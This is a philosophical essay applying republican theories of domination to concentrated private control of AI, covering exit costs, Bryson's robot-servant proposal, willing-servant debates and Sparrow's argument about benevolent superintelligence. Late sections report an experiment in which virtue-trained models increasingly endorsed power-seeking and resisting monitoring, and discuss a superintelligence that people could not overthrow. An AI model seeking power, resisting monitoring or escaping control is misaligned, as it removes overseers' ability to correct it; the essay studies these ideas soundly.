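# Whether concentrated private control of advanced AI amounts to domination

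## What domination means and how to test for it

In political philosophy, a person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices and they do not control that power. The idea belongs to republicanism, a tradition that runs from ancient Rome through the English and American revolutions and is unrelated to the US Republican Party. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived the tradition from the 1980s onwards. Their followers, usually called neo-republicans, hold that freedom is the absence of domination.

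The idea bears on artificial intelligence because a few frontier companies, the ones that build the most capable AI models, decide who may use those models, at what price and under what rules. A customer may have no complaint about how such a company treats it. Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* set out the more familiar view of freedom, negative liberty, on which people are free so far as nobody actually interferes with what they choose. On that view, the absence of any complaint would settle whether the customer is free. Republicans think it settles very little, and they argue from an old example about a slave.

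### The slave with a kindly master

Suppose the law lets a master treat his slaves as he likes, even whip them for no reason, but he leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that they are then also freer than a cruel master's slaves, and that a slave becomes freer as he learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Many people find this last conclusion hard to accept, because the slave has got better at handling his condition but the law still lets the master do what he likes. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

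Whole countries can be in the slave's position, even when they are governed lightly. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769, when Britain governed its American colonies lightly, that whoever could make the colonists pay one penny could make them pay their last. Counting interferences misses this power. A colony's government may pass more laws after independence than the empire did before it, and by that count independence has made the colonists less free.

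Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. All of them must be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through, because otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who has left every door open but can shut any of them at will. Anyone who walks through needs the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit calls this standby control. He argues that a husband has it when the law gives him powers his wife lacks, and that an employer has it when he may dismiss staff at will, even if the husband or employer would rather not have such powers.

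The Romans called a slave's dependence on a master's will *dominatio*. Pettit (2026) notes in *Domination and Subordination* that they thought this dependence took away freedom however much latitude the master allowed. Modern republicans add that any degree of domination takes away some freedom. The addition matters here because nobody's relation to a software supplier comes close to slavery.

### Pettit's definition

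Most later writers start from the definition in Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997): one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other could make. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) quotes this definition to argue that even a benevolent superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would dominate humanity.

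Interference covers more than force. An agent can remove an option, as a company does when it closes an account. It can attach a penalty to an option, which Pettit treats as replacing the option with a worse one. It can also misrepresent an option, by deceiving people about what is available or manipulating how they see it. An offer that people are free to refuse is not interference, because it adds an option without changing the others.

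The words "certain choices" mean that a person can be dominated in one area of life but not in another. Republicans care most about what Pettit calls the basic liberties, which everyone can exercise at the same time: the freedom to speak, associate, move, change jobs, and own and trade property under accepted rules. He leaves each society to specify its own list, which should cover what a person needs to function there, so he expects a technologically advanced society's list to differ from ancient Rome's. Whether access to an AI model belongs on the list therefore depends on how hard it is to function without one.

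The term "arbitrary" caused the most trouble. Pettit called power arbitrary when its holder alone decides how to use it and need not consider the interests of those affected, as they themselves see them. Such power can be predictable, since an observant slave can predict his master quite well. Discretion is not always arbitrary either. The US Federal Reserve has a great deal of discretion over monetary policy, but it answers for how it pursues publicly known goals. Still, the word suggests power used without good reasons, and on that reading a master with excellent reasons would dominate nobody. By *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit preferred the term uncontrolled interference, and *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) quotes him describing it as interference "that is uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end".

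Pettit illustrates control with an example in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice, however hard she pleads. If she asks for it sooner and Bob refuses, he interferes on her terms and so does not dominate her. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) shows that a small change to the example would make Bob's refusal domination. If he keeps the key because he has decided for himself that she is better off sober, he dominates her even though he means well.

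Good character is therefore no substitute for control over the power-holder. Pettit accepts only checks from outside the power-holder, or inner obstacles so strong that they make the person unable to act, as a phobia does. Moral conviction does not count because people sometimes act against their convictions. A company's mission statement does not by itself reduce its power, but a commitment that a court would enforce against the company does.

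Showing that a relationship involves domination does not settle whether it should end. Parents hold largely uncontrolled power over small children, but few people conclude that families should be abolished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the relationship is valuable as a whole but would be no worse with less arbitrary power, which is why legal rights for children were a gain. Non-domination is one good among several, so someone could accept that an AI company dominates its users to some degree and still think the product is worth having.

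According to Pettit, the degree of domination depends on how readily the power-holder could bring itself to interfere, whether its ability to do so is lasting or a passing opportunity, whether it has used that ability, what kind of interference is open to it, and how much difficulty or danger it would face. He gives no formula for combining these factors and doubts that one is needed.

### Private power, public power and what counts as control

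Republican theorists distinguish *dominium*, which is domination by private parties such as masters, employers or companies, from *imperium*, which is domination by the state. The remedies tend to work against each other, because a state strong enough to restrain powerful private parties is also strong enough to dominate everyone else.

Pettit relies on law to protect people against dominium: criminal law, the right to sue, special rights for workers and consumers, and powers of self-defence such as forming a union or bringing a class action. To protect them against imperium, he relies on constitutional limits, elections and contestation. Contestation means that those affected can challenge a decision and have it changed, through the courts, the press or protest, so a complaints form that nobody has to act on does not qualify. He thinks that under a well-designed system, people who lose out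 from a law can put it down to tough luck and need not suspect a will that is hostile or indifferent to them.

For private relations, Pettit proposes the eyeball test. People are free if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference that stems from the others' power to interfere. Because the reason must be a good one, the result depends more on people's circumstances, such as their legal protection, than on whether they are timid or defiant. The test allows large differences in wealth. One citizen may travel by private plane and another by bus, provided that neither has to be careful around the other. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, call the test rough and ready and restrict its use. It presupposes that somebody has the capacity to interfere, and shows only whether the protection against them is good enough.

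Frank Lovett's account is easier to apply to a commercial contract. In his *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), domination is the product of dependence, unequal power and arbitrariness. Dependence varies with exit cost, meaning what a person, firm or state would lose by leaving the relationship or changing supplier. An employee who could get an equally good job tomorrow depends little on their current boss. By 2022 Lovett had dropped the requirement of unequal power, persuaded by Andreas Schmidt's example of two equally fast gunslingers who are at each other's mercy because either could kill the other. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that the gunslingers endanger each other but neither dominates, because what is wrong with masters and tyrants is that they rank above their subjects.

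Lovett also differs from Pettit on what makes power arbitrary. He imagines a ruling group that agrees to have its privileges written down and enforced by independent judges. The rules still favour the group, but Lovett holds that they reduce its domination because the group can no longer do whatever it pleases. Pettit requires that the people subject to the power share in controlling it. Suppose an AI company publishes a usage policy that it wrote without its users but applies impartially. The policy reduces domination by Lovett's standard so far as it binds the company, while most of the domination remains by Pettit's. If the company can rewrite the policy at will next month, the policy does little to reduce domination by either standard.

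### A worked example

Suppose a firm runs its customer service on one supplier's AI model, and moving to anything else would cost it 4 million in rewritten software, retraining and lost business. The supplier can therefore demand almost 4 million worth of higher prices, extra data or changes to how the firm works, and the firm will lose less by giving in than by leaving. Suppose also that there is a 2 per cent chance that the supplier demands this much, and that otherwise it demands nothing.

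Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 80,000. The firm's exposure to the supplier's will is the most the supplier could take if it chose to, which is 4 million.

Someone who equates freedom with the absence of actual interference will find no loss of freedom 98 times out of 100. A more careful defender of negative liberty will also count likely interference and use the figure of 80,000. A republican will use the figure of 4 million, which doesn't change even if the supplier behaves perfectly.

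Two possible improvements illustrate the difference. In the first, the supplier appoints a kinder chief executive, and the chance of exploitation falls to 0.25 per cent. In the second, a rival offers a compatible model, which reduces the cost of leaving to 500,000, but the original supplier's inclinations don't change.

| Situation | Exposure | Chance of full exploitation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
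| Starting position | 4,000,000 | 2% | 80,000 |
| Kinder chief executive | 4,000,000 | 0.25% | 10,000 |
| Rival supplier | 500,000 | 2% | 10,000 |

The two improvements reduce expected loss by the same amount, but the rival cuts exposure by seven-eighths, while the kinder chief executive leaves it unchanged. An enforceable contract that capped the supplier's demands at 500,000 would reduce exposure as much as the rival does, even without competition.

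The 4 million figure measures what the supplier could extract, and money is only a stand-in for the choices the supplier could dictate. Losing that sum would be a nuisance to a multinational but would ruin a small business, so one might pass the eyeball test and the other fail it. The reason the chance is only 2 per cent also matters. If the supplier holds back because regulators would fine it, an outside check is keeping the chance low, and the true exposure is less than 4 million. A republican will give the low chance no weight if the supplier holds back out of decency, because that restraint depends on the supplier's own will.

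### Whether only the probability of interference matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of negative liberty, think republicans have found no separate kind of freedom. They measure a person's freedom by all the options open to that person, including combinations of options. The kindly master's slave can speak his mind or avoid a whipping, but he may well be unable to do both. The master's power therefore already reduces the slave's negative liberty, to the extent that it makes interference likely. *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (Carter 2008) distinguishes two ways liberals and republicans might reach equivalent judgements about who is free. They may be describing one phenomenon in different words, or two phenomena that usually occur together. On Carter and Kramer's view, the 80,000 in the invented case reflects everything relevant to the firm's freedom.

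The usual reply is that the two theories recommend different things. Someone who wants only to make interference unlikely can try to improve the master's character, as writers of advice manuals for princes did for centuries. A republican wants to reduce the master's power. The kinder chief executive is an example of the first remedy, and the rival supplier is an example of the second.

Republicans also consider probability. Lovett and Pettit argue that we should assume the powerful party wants to interfere, however unlikely that is, and make the attempt as likely as possible to fail. The firm would be well protected if a court would stop a hostile supplier 19 times in 20, and at the supplier's mercy if nothing would stop it. The 2 per cent does not affect either judgement.

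Ian Shapiro raises a harder case for republicans who define domination as a capacity to interfere. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to beat up only the black ones. On a pure capacity theory, he dominates all the smaller children equally, although the black children are plainly worse off. Republicans can answer that domination is not the only wrong involved. Some have moved closer to the critics. *Being Free, Feeling Free* (Laborde 2024) describes unfreedom as subjection to a risk of arbitrary interference, and gives a role to what people are warranted in believing about how likely that interference is.

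The objection shows that exposure is not the only useful figure. A firm deciding how much insurance to buy should look at the 80,000. But the 2 per cent chance that the supplier turns on its customers is the least certain number in the example, because it depends on future owners, managers and finances that nobody can observe. Engineers and accountants can estimate the cost of leaving a supplier, so even people unconvinced by the philosophical reply have a practical reason to start from exposure.

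### Whether any large enough group dominates everyone

Simpson, by contrast, argues that republican freedom is impossible. Simpson considers a slave with three masters, who all happen to be benevolent. No master can coerce the slave alone, but any two can together. Simpson holds that the masters dominate the slave, who has no protection except their goodwill and would still be wise to keep it. But everyone in society lives among people who could join forces to overpower them. If that possibility is enough for domination, then everyone is always unfree.

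Republicans might want to deny that people who have not combined have any joint power. Niko Kolodny formulated, without endorsing it, a test that would support this denial. It counts an agent as dominating only if the agent would succeed in interfering if they wanted to, with everybody else's will held fixed. None of the three benevolent masters dominates by this test. Simpson answers that republicans cannot accept the test, because they rely on the people to keep the state in check, in the last resort by rising against it, and no single citizen can do that. Republicans must therefore either grant that scattered citizens have a joint power before they use it, in which case the three masters have one too, or accept that nothing checks the state and that it dominates everyone.

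Lovett and Pettit reply with the case of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her successfully if they acted together, but a random pair can't do that unless each knows the other wants to and they share an obvious plan. In a healthy society, sounding out a stranger about an assault is risky, so neighbours never gain that knowledge or form a plan. By contrast, each white customer of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century knew that the rest would back up anyone who ordered a black customer out. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a capable team, and it dominated the black customer even if nobody spoke. Citizens are also a capable team against their government when protesters can count on others to support them.

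This largely rescues the ideal, but it relies partly on people's decency, which republicans would not accept as protection against a single master. The jogger is safe because her neighbours do not expect one another to join in an assault, partly because most of them are decent people. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, accepts that republican freedom may be possible, but finds its demand for protection too vague to settle the question.

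The objection has little force against a single company. A corporation has a chain of command, settled procedures and lasting purposes, so it can act against a customer without anyone having to organise a conspiracy. When there are several companies, the question of whether they can act as a team returns. Lovett and Pettit concede that a small number of masters may find it very easy to meet the conditions for acting together. In the invented case, a rival supplier that watches the first one's prices and follows them may add less to the firm's freedom than the table suggests.

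Kolodny's disagreement with republicans is broader. In 2014 he held that a powerful person who is firmly disposed not to interfere with others need not stand above them in an objectionable hierarchy. Lovett and Pettit reject this view because they regard such a disposition as mere self-restraint. In 2023 Kolodny challenged the central role republicans give freedom as non-domination in determining what a state owes its citizens, and Pettit responds to that challenge in the 2026 paper.

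### Domination without an identifiable dominator

Lovett writes that to be dominated is to have a master. Nineteenth-century American labour republicans thought this idea was too narrow. A worker could leave any particular boss but could not do without one, because a few people owned the land, the tools and the materials. Before he took a job, no employer had power over him, but he still had to work for one. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination, meaning subjection to a class of power-holders or a set of rules, which need not involve a single identifiable master. William Clare Roberts finds a more impersonal version in Marx, for whom the market compels producers to do whatever is most profitable, regardless of what they think best.

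Gädeke (2019) distinguishes opportunistic power from domination, which has a structural dimension. A mugger has uncontrolled power over his victim during the encounter, but Gädeke regards this power as opportunistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with an escaped slave who robs an elderly slaveholder. The robber has the upper hand for a few minutes, but law and custom are still on the slaveholder's side, so it would be odd to call the slaveholder dominated.

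Pettit and Lovett hold that domination requires an agent who dominates, and that structures dominate only in a derived sense. Poverty, racist norms or one-sided bargaining rules "facilitate or program for domination", in Pettit's words, by making it more or less certain that somebody will dominate the people they disadvantage. Critics answer that this misses part of what is wrong. In *Replies*, Kolodny reports Elena Icardi's argument that Gädeke's account, unlike Kolodny's, can identify a kind of objectionable power asymmetry in which the power has no identifiable holder.

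Some of the disagreement is about words, since both camps would change the law that leaves workers without alternatives. But it also affects which remedies would work. If the problem is a particular agent, one can restrain that agent or take away its power, but if it is the structure, a change of management or a choice between two suppliers on the same terms leaves people where they were. It can be hard to tell which is the case, as in warehouses where software sets the workload and cuts the hours of slow workers. The power looks impersonal because the workers have nobody to argue with, but Pettit or Lovett would look for the company that installed the software and could switch it off.

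### Five questions

These arguments yield five questions that one can put to any holder of power over AI, and to any plan for restraining it.

1. What choices can the power-holder interfere in? Removing an option, penalising it and misrepresenting it all count. Power over what someone may say or where they may work weighs more than power over a convenience.

2. What does exit cost? The answer should cover everything a person, firm or state would lose by leaving, in relation to what they can bear to lose, and should allow for the possibility that the alternatives come with the same terms.

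3. Who can check the power? The check has to come from outside the power-holder and to work even if the power-holder turns hostile. It also matters whether those affected can use it themselves, as Pettit requires, or depend on rules that others wrote and enforce.

4. Is there an identifiable dominator, or only a structure? A founder, a board or a company acting as one body can each be a dominator. So can several companies, if they are in a position to act together. Where no such agent turns up, people may still have no acceptable way to refuse the relationship.

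5. Would the proposed remedy create a new dominator? A ministry that takes over a company's models ends the company's dominium and may acquire an imperium of its own, so its exit costs and outside checks need the same scrutiny as the company's.

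## The machine as slave and its owner as master

Republicans use the master and his slave to explain what is wrong with domination. Some writers on AI have used the same pair to ask how people should treat machines. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson proposed that manufacturers build and sell robots as slaves and that the law treat them as such, because calling them companions misleads people about what they are. She defines a robot as anything artificial that turns perception into action in the world, which includes a digital assistant that listens and talks.

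Her proposal concerns how an owner should treat a machine. It has no direct implications for whether AI companies dominate the public, which is a question about how owners relate to other people.

### Bryson's argument

The word "slaves" normally refers to people whom somebody owns. Bryson says she uses it to mean "servants you own", and she thinks a machine can be a servant without being a person.

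She starts from ownership. People design, manufacture and operate robots, and they set a robot's goals either directly or by deciding how it will learn. Even the goals a robot learns result from a human decision. A robot can be frustrated only if its makers give it goals it cannot meet, and it will mind being frustrated only if they program it to.

Bryson argues that treating such a machine as a person does harm. People have limited time and attention for one another, and they will give some of it to the machine. More important for politics, people can escape responsibility. When a tool causes damage, the fault ordinarily lies with its operator, or with the manufacturer if the tool was defective, but they escape blame if it can be placed on the robot. Bryson compares this to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, while ignoring the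 chain of command above them. Her everyday example is an unstaffed railway station, which works well until a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved a salary and also reduced its responsibility to what a machine can do.

Bryson concludes that builders have a duty to make only robots to which their owners owe nothing. Builders should back up a robot's memory continuously and mass-produce its body, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a robot or a person from a fire. They should also avoid human shapes where they can, and give owners access to the program as well as the friendly interface. For anyone who dislikes having servants, she alternatively describes a robot whose only goals come from its owner as an extension of that owner.

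The argument does not show that people owe nothing to what they design and own. Parents who engineered a child to enjoy housework would have fixed some of the child's goals, but they still would not own the child. Bryson can accept this, because she concludes that nobody should build a machine with moral claims on us. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she argues that science cannot discover whether AI deserves moral standing, since societies construct both their machines and their ethics, and she infers that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". But builders can fulfil this duty only if they know how to avoid making a person. Developers now obtain most of a model's behaviour by training it on data, and they cannot choose its traits as precisely as her proposal assumes.

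### The trouble with the word "slave"

In the mid-1990s Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, yet colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. According to "The Robot Uprising", an episode of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, she tried twice to publish a paper about this reaction, with little success, and chose the blunter title for her third attempt.

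Bryson later regretted calling robots slaves. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) explains that she had assumed everyone agreed humans could not be slaves, so calling robots slaves was a way of saying they are not human. She came to think that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she dropped the line from her talks. She also excludes the artificial people of much science fiction from her proposal. She regards them as modified clones that would inherit the difficulties apes have with subordination, so owning them would be wrong and would damage them permanently.

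Some critics object to more than a word's associations. *Sex Robot Matters* asks how the discussion of AI and robots became fused with one about slavery and rights. Advertisers contributed to this. An article in The Conversation quotes a 1950s advertisement that promised slavery, abolished by Lincoln, would be back by 1965, with robots as everybody's personal slaves, a joke that works only for readers who picture themselves as the owners.

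The philosopher David Gunkel objects to borrowing the law of slavery as well as its vocabulary. Roman law treated a slave as property in some respects and as a person in others, which makes it a tempting model for machines that fit neither category well. Gunkel thinks that anyone who adopts this model treats one culture's division between persons and things as universal, and risks reproducing the injustices of colonialism. *Robot Rights?* (2020) argues instead that scientists preoccupied with imaginary future machines forget the harm existing AI systems do to people. This is a stronger objection to advocates of robot rights than to Bryson, who has a similar worry.

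These objections are good reasons to drop the word "slave" and to avoid relying on Roman slave law. They do not affect Bryson's claims about ownership and responsibility, which she can restate by calling robots tools, as she often does. Republicans also have their own reason to avoid the comparison, which is that it leaves out what made slavery wrong. The law put a slave's choices under someone else's control even though he was capable of running his own life, whereas a dishwasher has no choices to control.

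### Aristotle, Čapek and Wiener

Aristotle connected machines with slaves in the *Politics*, where he wrote that if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. Some of his contemporaries thought slavery was unjust because it rested on convention and force. He answered that some people are slaves by nature, because they cannot deliberate properly and are better off under a master.

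Josiah Ober, a political theorist and historian of ancient Greece, argued in a 2021 talk that Aristotle invented the idea of natural slaves to rescue his theory of human flourishing. Aristotle held that human beings flourish by using reason and speech to govern themselves together, and that a life of menial work under someone else's orders corrupts this ability. But somebody had to do the menial work. Natural slaves, whose souls it could not damage, would have solved the problem, but no such people existed. Ober suggests that AI could take their place if designers can create a kind of intelligence that permanent subordination does not harm. He admits that he has no idea how to do this, and that an AI with truly human intelligence would raise the old moral problem again.

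Mechanical servants would meet only part of Ober's requirement. He thinks people also need communities without a boss, and he applies this to workplaces and social media platforms whose rules come from the top. A society could have the self-weaving looms Aristotle imagined and still not meet the requirement if a handful of people owned them and set the terms for everyone else.

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, and is based on the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Loh and Loh say in *Social Robotics and the Good Life* that Čapek's artificial slave became the guiding idea in the development of robotics. In the play, a factory makes robots out of synthetic flesh and sells them as cheap workers, until they rebel and kill almost all humans. People remember the rebellion, but before it the robots fight under human orders. When human workers riot against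 the robots, other people give the robots guns to use on the rioters, and governments then turn robots into soldiers and fight a string of wars with them.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, doubted that such obedience could last. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have directed his master's actions instead of carrying out his wishes. Wiener also warned about machines that do exactly what their instructions require. Such machines may act too fast for people to intervene, so he argued that users should be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. The owner may lose control in either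 case, and the second danger exists whether or not the machine has a will of its own.

### Hegel's bondsman and the tragedy of the master

In Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the master is worse off than he expected even though the slave obeys him. Two self-conscious beings meet, and each believes that it is independent but can be certain of this only if the other acknowledges it. They fight, each risking its life to prove that it values its independence more than life. Killing the other would defeat the purpose, because the dead cannot acknowledge anyone. One of them gives in out of fear and becomes the slave, and the other becomes the master.

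The bondsman now acknowledges the lord, but this acknowledgement is worth little to the lord because he regards the bondsman as a mere thing. The lord also stops working and deals with the world only through the bondsman, who prepares what the lord consumes. The bondsman has to restrain his own desires while he shapes materials for someone else, but he sees his skill in what he has made and comes to understand himself as independent. By the end, the lord depends on the bondsman for both his living and his standing.

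It is doubtful that a machine can fill the role of Hegel's bondsman. Juchniewicz (2024), in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of “the Technological Other”*, notes that recognition in its usual sense is mutual and requires self-consciousness. She discusses Nolen Gertz's proposal that the other party need only appear conscious, which he illustrates with American soldiers in Iraq who treated bomb-disposal robots as members of the team. She herself proposes one-way recognition, in which people show regard for a machine that is unaware of it. One-way recognition may explain the soldiers' behaviour, but it would not satisfy the lord, who wants somebody to recognise him. In the slides *Ethics panel*, Bryson describes a wish close to the lord's, in which people want AI "equals" over which they have complete dominion.

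Mark Coeckelbergh's article *The tragedy of the master* (2015) draws on the part of Hegel's story about work to respond to warnings that robots will enslave humanity. He argues that the main problem is that people remain masters, because automation threatens to make them vulnerable, alienated and automated. He takes work to mean mixing one's labour with nature, so someone who only watches over an automatic process is not working. Someone who repairs the machine is working, and has practical knowledge that the supervisor lacks. A surgeon who operates through a robot is somewhere in between, since the surgeon still performs much of the action.

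Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, reaches a similar conclusion without drawing on Hegel. He fears that people will become passive recipients of what machines do for them. One of his examples is an official who refuses somebody welfare payments because an algorithm suggests fraud. An official who does not understand the recommendation and cannot question it does little more than approve it. Danaher thinks people will have fewer occasions and less desire to act responsibly, not that they will lose the capacity to do so.

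Coeckelbergh then questions his own argument. He objects to the assumptions about people and technology behind talk of masters and slaves. He also notes that "servant" may be a better translation of Hegel's *Knecht*, but keeps "slave" to match the popular discussion. He still finds the vocabulary useful for drawing attention to relations between humans, including the power that some gain over others through automation and the loss of jobs.

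The tragedy Coeckelbergh describes needs amending, because the "we" who remain masters are in very different positions. Suppose a firm's accountants forget how to do the books without an AI model. They are masters in Coeckelbergh's sense, since they give the orders and have lost the skill. But they depend on the company that supplies the model, whose engineers still know how to build and repair it. In Hegel's story the bondsman gains what the lord loses, but an unconscious machine gains nothing, so the advantage goes to whoever controls it.

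### Servants made to want their work

If someone ignored Bryson's advice and built an AI that was a person, the obvious worry is that it would literally be a slave. Petersen, in a chapter of *Robot Ethics*, agrees that artificial people are possible and could have full ethical standing, but he denies that giving them menial work would have to be a new form of slavery. He imagines a Person-o-matic, a machine that can make a person to any specification. If it makes someone who loves doing laundry, she does what she most wants to do, and nobody has overridden an earlier wish, because she had none.

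Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree with Petersen. In a 2020 paper they argue that an AI with the moral standing of a human being should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its designers would selfishly impose. Their example is Sun Probe, an AI designed to want to fly into the sun. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reports their view that, if the mission is trivial enough, Sun Probe's willingness shows a lack of self-respect and it was wrong to create it. The paper adds that makers of willing servants may deny them any chance to reflect on and change their values. It also describes a fictional company, OpenMind, that cannot make its AI, Emma, wholeheartedly endorse servitude from the start. The comparison with the Person-o-matic would then fail, even if Petersen is right about the laundry example.

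In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales argues that the wrong lies in violating the servant's autonomy, and that her happiness does not remove it. He concedes that the issue arises only if AIs can have moral status. But he thinks this possibility should be taken seriously, because several prominent theories hold that consciousness comes from certain ways of processing information, which future AIs might share.

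A defender of willing servants can reply that nobody chooses their first values. Children get theirs from genes and upbringing, and we do not conclude that their parents have enslaved them. This reply works well against anyone who thinks values must be self-made. It is weaker against the objection about reflection, because most children can reject what their parents taught them, and decent parents do not choose a child's values to spare themselves work.

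Republicans have a simpler test. They ask what would happen if the servant changed her mind. If her owner could then retrain or delete her, he dominates her now, however content she is. She is like Berlin's prisoner who has learned to like prison, except that someone else adapted her in advance. If she could leave and the law would protect her, she would be more like an enthusiastic employee. A designer who made her unable to change her mind would still face the objection, because he would have removed her other options before she could consider them.

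### From the machine to other people

An obedient machine can increase its owner's power over other people whether or not it is a person. Suppose a landlord has 2,000 tenants, and their contracts let him end a lease for any breach, however small. A clerk needs a day to check one tenant's messages, payments and complaints for breaches, so his eight clerks can check each tenant about once a year, and most small lapses go unnoticed. He then buys software that checks all the tenants' records overnight. His contracts and intentions have not changed, but by the next morning he can have grounds for evicting almost any of them.

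Pettit argues that how far one party dominates another depends partly on how difficult it is to interfere, and for the landlord most of that difficulty has gone. He also no longer has eight employees who might have refused an order or warned a tenant. Losing such people matters far more when the employer is a ruler and the employees are soldiers. Whether the software has feelings would make no difference to the tenants. They would be safer if it could refuse orders, but an ordinary program with fixed limits can do that too.

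*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on how much protection such refusals give. The researchers trained language models on different sets of written principles. One set drew on Aristotle's account of how a free, rational agent flourishes, another on his account of the natural slave, and a third was a generic list of rules for being helpful and harmless. They had a model criticise and rewrite its answers in light of the principles, then trained on the rewritten answers. They tested whether the models would seek power, resist monitoring or stand their ground against people, and whether they would help users with things like weapons, harassment and misinformation.

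The models trained to be subordinate were the least likely to seek power or resist control, and the most likely to help users do harm. The models trained on virtue were especially good at refusing harmful requests, but with more training they increasingly endorsed and displayed behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI. This is close to the conflict Wiener described. The main experiments used a small model and the replications used larger ones, but none was among the most capable models available in 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is uncertain. The tests also measured misuse only by users, whereas an owner who controls the training can train the refusals away.

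Neither kind of model protects the tenants satisfactorily. A subordinate model does whatever the landlord wants. A virtuous one might refuse to help him evict a family for a trivial reason, but the family would then depend on the judgement of a machine it does not control either.

A machine can obey its owner without giving the owner power over anyone else, as a dishwasher does. The landlord gains power because his software works on matters that affect the tenants' choices and they have nothing comparable. If the tenants had software that checked his claims and drafted appeals, and a tribunal had to hear those appeals, he would lose much of his advantage. Bryson hopes that the number of robot owners will keep growing, and wide ownership would reduce such advantages for the same reason.

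But most people who use the most capable AI do not own it. Bryson wanted owners to have access to the robot's program. Someone who subscribes to a hosted model has only an account, while the company keeps the model and can change its behaviour for every customer at once. Even the landlord is a master only within limits his supplier sets. Bryson later acknowledged that most people do not build the AI they encounter. An open-weight model, which users can run on their own computers, is closer to the robot she had in mind.

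Commanding machines could also affect other people by changing the owner's character. The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI* argues that a robot tool is not comparable to a human slave, but that their owners are comparable. It cites Thomas Jefferson's remark that the children of slaveholders learned tyranny by watching their parents, and suggests that people who get used to commanding lifelike machines will have less patience with one another. This is plausible, but the essay supports it with a historical analogy and an anecdote about a man and his chatbot, and offers no evidence that commanding machines makes people more domineering. Domination also does not require a domineering owner, because a landlord who has the software has the same power over his tenants however polite he is.

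### The five questions

The owner already had some power over most of the choices at stake. The landlord could always end a lease, and an employer who buys similar software could already dismiss people. The machine lets them use such powers against many more people at little cost. The owner can interfere in the machine's own choices only if the machine is capable of making choices.

A tenant can leave a landlord by moving house, and the software doesn't make this harder as long as other landlords don't use it. Once most of them do, moving no longer gets the tenant away from the scrutiny. An AI person who could run only on her owner's computers would be much worse off than any tenant, since leaving him would mean ceasing to exist.

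When the owner no longer needs staff who might refuse, courts and tribunals have to do more to restrain him. The AI supplier can also restrain him from outside, by building refusals into the model or closing his account, but the tenants have no say in whether it does.

Bryson's comparison of a robot to an extension of its owner makes the dominator easy to identify. When a landlord's software selects a family for eviction, the landlord has selected it, and he cannot blame the algorithm. The software's supplier has its own power over the landlord, and through him over the tenants.

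Each of the obvious remedies could create a new dominator. Granting legal personhood to machines that are not persons would let their owners shift blame onto them. Granting it to machines that are persons might be just, but the most capable could acquire power that nobody controls. Building machines to refuse some orders would protect some tenants, but it would also let the company that writes the refusals decide what every owner may do with the machine.

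## Rule by a benevolent superintelligence

A superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than its owners, might not stay under their control. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" more loosely, for all AI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that people might never regain control once computers had it, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

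Many researchers who worry about superintelligence try to work out how to make it friendly, so that it would keep caring about human interests. Sparrow argues that even if they succeeded, people would not be free, because they would depend on its goodwill as pets depend on a kind owner.

### Sparrow's argument

The argument has five premises.

1. People should want to be free, and nobody is free while something dominates them.
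2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and they do not control its power.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices at will.
4. People could not overthrow it or force it to stop.
5. Friendliness affects what an AI wants to do and leaves its power as it was.

It follows that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity. Sparrow has no firm view on whether anyone could build one. He concludes that people who think AI research might produce one should reconsider doing the research.

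The fourth premise separates a superintelligence from a democratic government, which also has great power over people. Sparrow thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom if the government has to justify its actions in terms citizens accept, and if citizens who are not convinced can stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. He takes the fourth premise from writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect a superintelligence to outwit any attempt to limit its power. He calls this an article of faith among them, but they could not easily give it up. They worry so much about friendliness because they think nobody could stop an unfriendly AI.

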